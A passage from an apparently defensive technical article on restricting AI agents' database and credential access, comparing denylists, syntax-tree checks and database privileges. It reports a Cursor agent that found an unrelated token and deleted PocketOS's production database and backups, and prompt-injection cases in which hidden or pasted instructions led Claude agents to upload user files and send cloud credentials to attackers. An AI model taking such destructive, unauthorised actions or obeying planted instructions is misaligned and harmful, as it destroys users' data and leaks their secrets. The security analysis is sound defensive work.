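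A narrow role doesn't prevent this, because every role can change the time limit for its own session. The new setting lasted until the connection had been idle for ten seconds, so it could last much longer on a busy server. No data changed, but other users could no longer get answers.

The server's developers had assumed that each tool call would start with a clean session. Datadog's patch makes that true by closing the connection after each call, so every call needs a new login. The leftover setting would be more serious in a database whose row policies read the shop's number from the session, because one shop's agent could then receive another shop's rows without trying to.

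Sharing a role also makes an agent's actions harder to trace. If 20 managers' agents all log in as `reporter`, the database's records show that `reporter` sent a query but not on whose behalf. The MCP server has to record who each query was for, or use a separate role for each person.

### What a correctly configured role still allows

Roles probably fail most often because they have more rights than the agent needs. AWS warns against superuser and master-user logins, and against `rds_superuser`, the administrator role on its managed databases. These roles bypass row-level security, and they can also end other users' sessions and read the catalogs that hold credentials. A table's owner is also a poor choice, because in PostgreSQL an owner who revokes their own right to change the table can always grant it back to themselves.

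A role can also do damage using only the rights it needs, because the SELECT privilege doesn't limit how much work a query requires. If `orders` has a million rows and an agent joins the table to itself but omits the condition that matches the rows, the database has to consider a trillion combinations. The agent can change its session's time limit, so the MCP server should time each query and cancel any that run too long. An administrator can also limit how many connections a role may open at once. Running slow reports on a standby server keeps them away from the database that takes customers' orders.

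Privileges can't stop an agent from accumulating information across permitted queries. The database checks whether a role may run each query but doesn't track what earlier queries revealed. Wu points out that an agent can read a whole table by requesting it in pages or columns, with each request permitted. Counting the rows returned doesn't solve this, because a one-row total can depend on millions of rows. A search like the one in Wu's experiment, which narrowed down the largest receipt, can find any 64-bit value in 64 questions, because each answer halves the range.

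FactGate's running totals, which cut that search short, also count queries from any sub-agents, so an agent can't get a new allowance by delegating. FactGate limits what it releases but not what an agent may infer from it. In tests on one machine, queries through FactGate took 21.8 to 144 times as long as queries sent directly to the database. For most reporting agents, a view that contains only totals would limit disclosure with less overhead.

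Write privileges raise a harder problem. An agent that corrects order statuses needs to be able to update them:

`GRANT UPDATE (status) ON sales.orders TO order_fixer;`

The agent would also need to read enough of the table to find the right order. The grant prevents this agent from changing prices or addresses, but allows it to mark every order as cancelled. A row policy can narrow the grant by accepting only certain new values. In a similar example in PostgreSQL's manual, users may update their own account record, but one of its fields accepts only programs from a fixed list. A policy of this kind cannot check whether the customer asked to cancel order 1042. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to cancel it, the database accepts the change because the agent is allowed to make that change to that row.

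Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes the same kind of failure in network controls. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own API. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network control allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

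Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function available there, and fixed the flaw by rejecting requests that don't carry the virtual machine's own token. A database administrator can likewise ask what else the agent could do with each privilege. The answer depends on the agent's other tools. For example, an agent that can read customers' addresses and send email can disclose those addresses without breaking any database rule.

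The database's own code can also have flaws. In August 2026, PostgreSQL (2026) released an update that fixed 28 security vulnerabilities. That count includes all kinds of security flaws, so it doesn't show how often privilege checks fail, but on an unpatched server, even a carefully configured role may not limit an agent to the privileges it was granted.

### A stronger credential within reach

A database can limit only the accounts that log in to it. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026 through a credential unrelated to the database's roles.

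Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database and backups with one call to Railway, its hosting provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), it encountered a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It then searched the code and found a token for Railway's interface in a file unrelated to its task.

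According to an article on bubbles.town, someone had created the token to add and remove internet domain names, but it could also delete production volumes. Railway didn't ask for confirmation before the deletion, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS's maker hadn't realised the token allowed this and eventually recovered the data. The Verge also advises caution about the details, because some come from the agent's own explanation.

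The agent sent no SQL, so an SQL filter would have had nothing to check. A narrow database role would not have helped either, because deleting the storage under a database doesn't require logging in to it. The company wrongly assumed that a token created for one purpose could do only that. Any of several measures would have prevented or reduced the damage: a token limited to domain names, a token stored where the agent couldn't read it, a confirmation step for deletions, or recent backups kept elsewhere.

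The incident also shows that an agent can get past an obstacle without an attacker's help. The obstacle was a failed credential, not a filter's refusal, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. But an agent that responded the same way to a refused UPDATE would look for another login, and a developer's computer often contains several.

Anthropic tries to keep credentials out of the agent's environment. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced rights that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own access. The user's credentials aren't in the virtual machine, so code running there can't steal them, whether it runs because of an attacker, a careless user or a model looking for another way to finish a task.

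Anthropic's article also describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic argues that only limits on the agent's file access and network connections could have reliably prevented this, because the request appeared to come from the user.

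A database tool can follow the same design. The MCP server holds the database password, and the agent receives only a tool and its results. This separation fails if a coding agent can run commands under the same user account as the server, because the agent can then read the server's configuration file. The administrator should run the server on another machine or under a separate account, and remove other database passwords from the files the agent can open.

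Anthropic gives no figures on how much harm this arrangement has prevented, but it reports that the standard parts of its systems, such as the software that runs virtual machines, held up, while a control it wrote itself failed. Database privileges are likewise an old and widely used mechanism, whereas most filters in MCP servers are new code that few people have tried to break.

### The three kinds of check compared

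| | Denylist | Syntax-tree check | Database privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The characters of the request | The statements and names that a parser finds in the request | The role's rights to the tables, columns and functions that the query uses |
| What defeats it | A missing word or feature, or a spelling that the patterns don't match | A parser that differs from the database's, a missing rule, or code behind a permitted name | An account with too many rights, code that runs with its owner's rights, a stronger credential elsewhere, or harmful use of a right the task needs |
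| What it costs | Little to write, but it needs constant additions and refuses harmless text | A parser for each dialect, a rule for every permitted form, and refusals of legitimate queries | An administrator's time to set up and review roles, and separate controls for heavy queries and accumulated disclosure |
| Evidence for what defeats it | Chen and Lin's counts of incomplete lists, which cover shell commands, and the gaps found in the SQL lists of AWS and ProxySQL | The flaws in pgAdmin and Postgres MCP Pro, and An and colleagues' comparison of parsers | The exemptions that PostgreSQL documents, and the PocketOS incident, a single case that the founder reported |
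| Evidence for its cost | False alarms that Halfond and colleagues describe but do not count | FactGate's acceptance of 55% of ordinary reporting queries, from a test by Wu of one restricted form of SQL | The setup steps that AWS recommends, with no measurement of the time they take |
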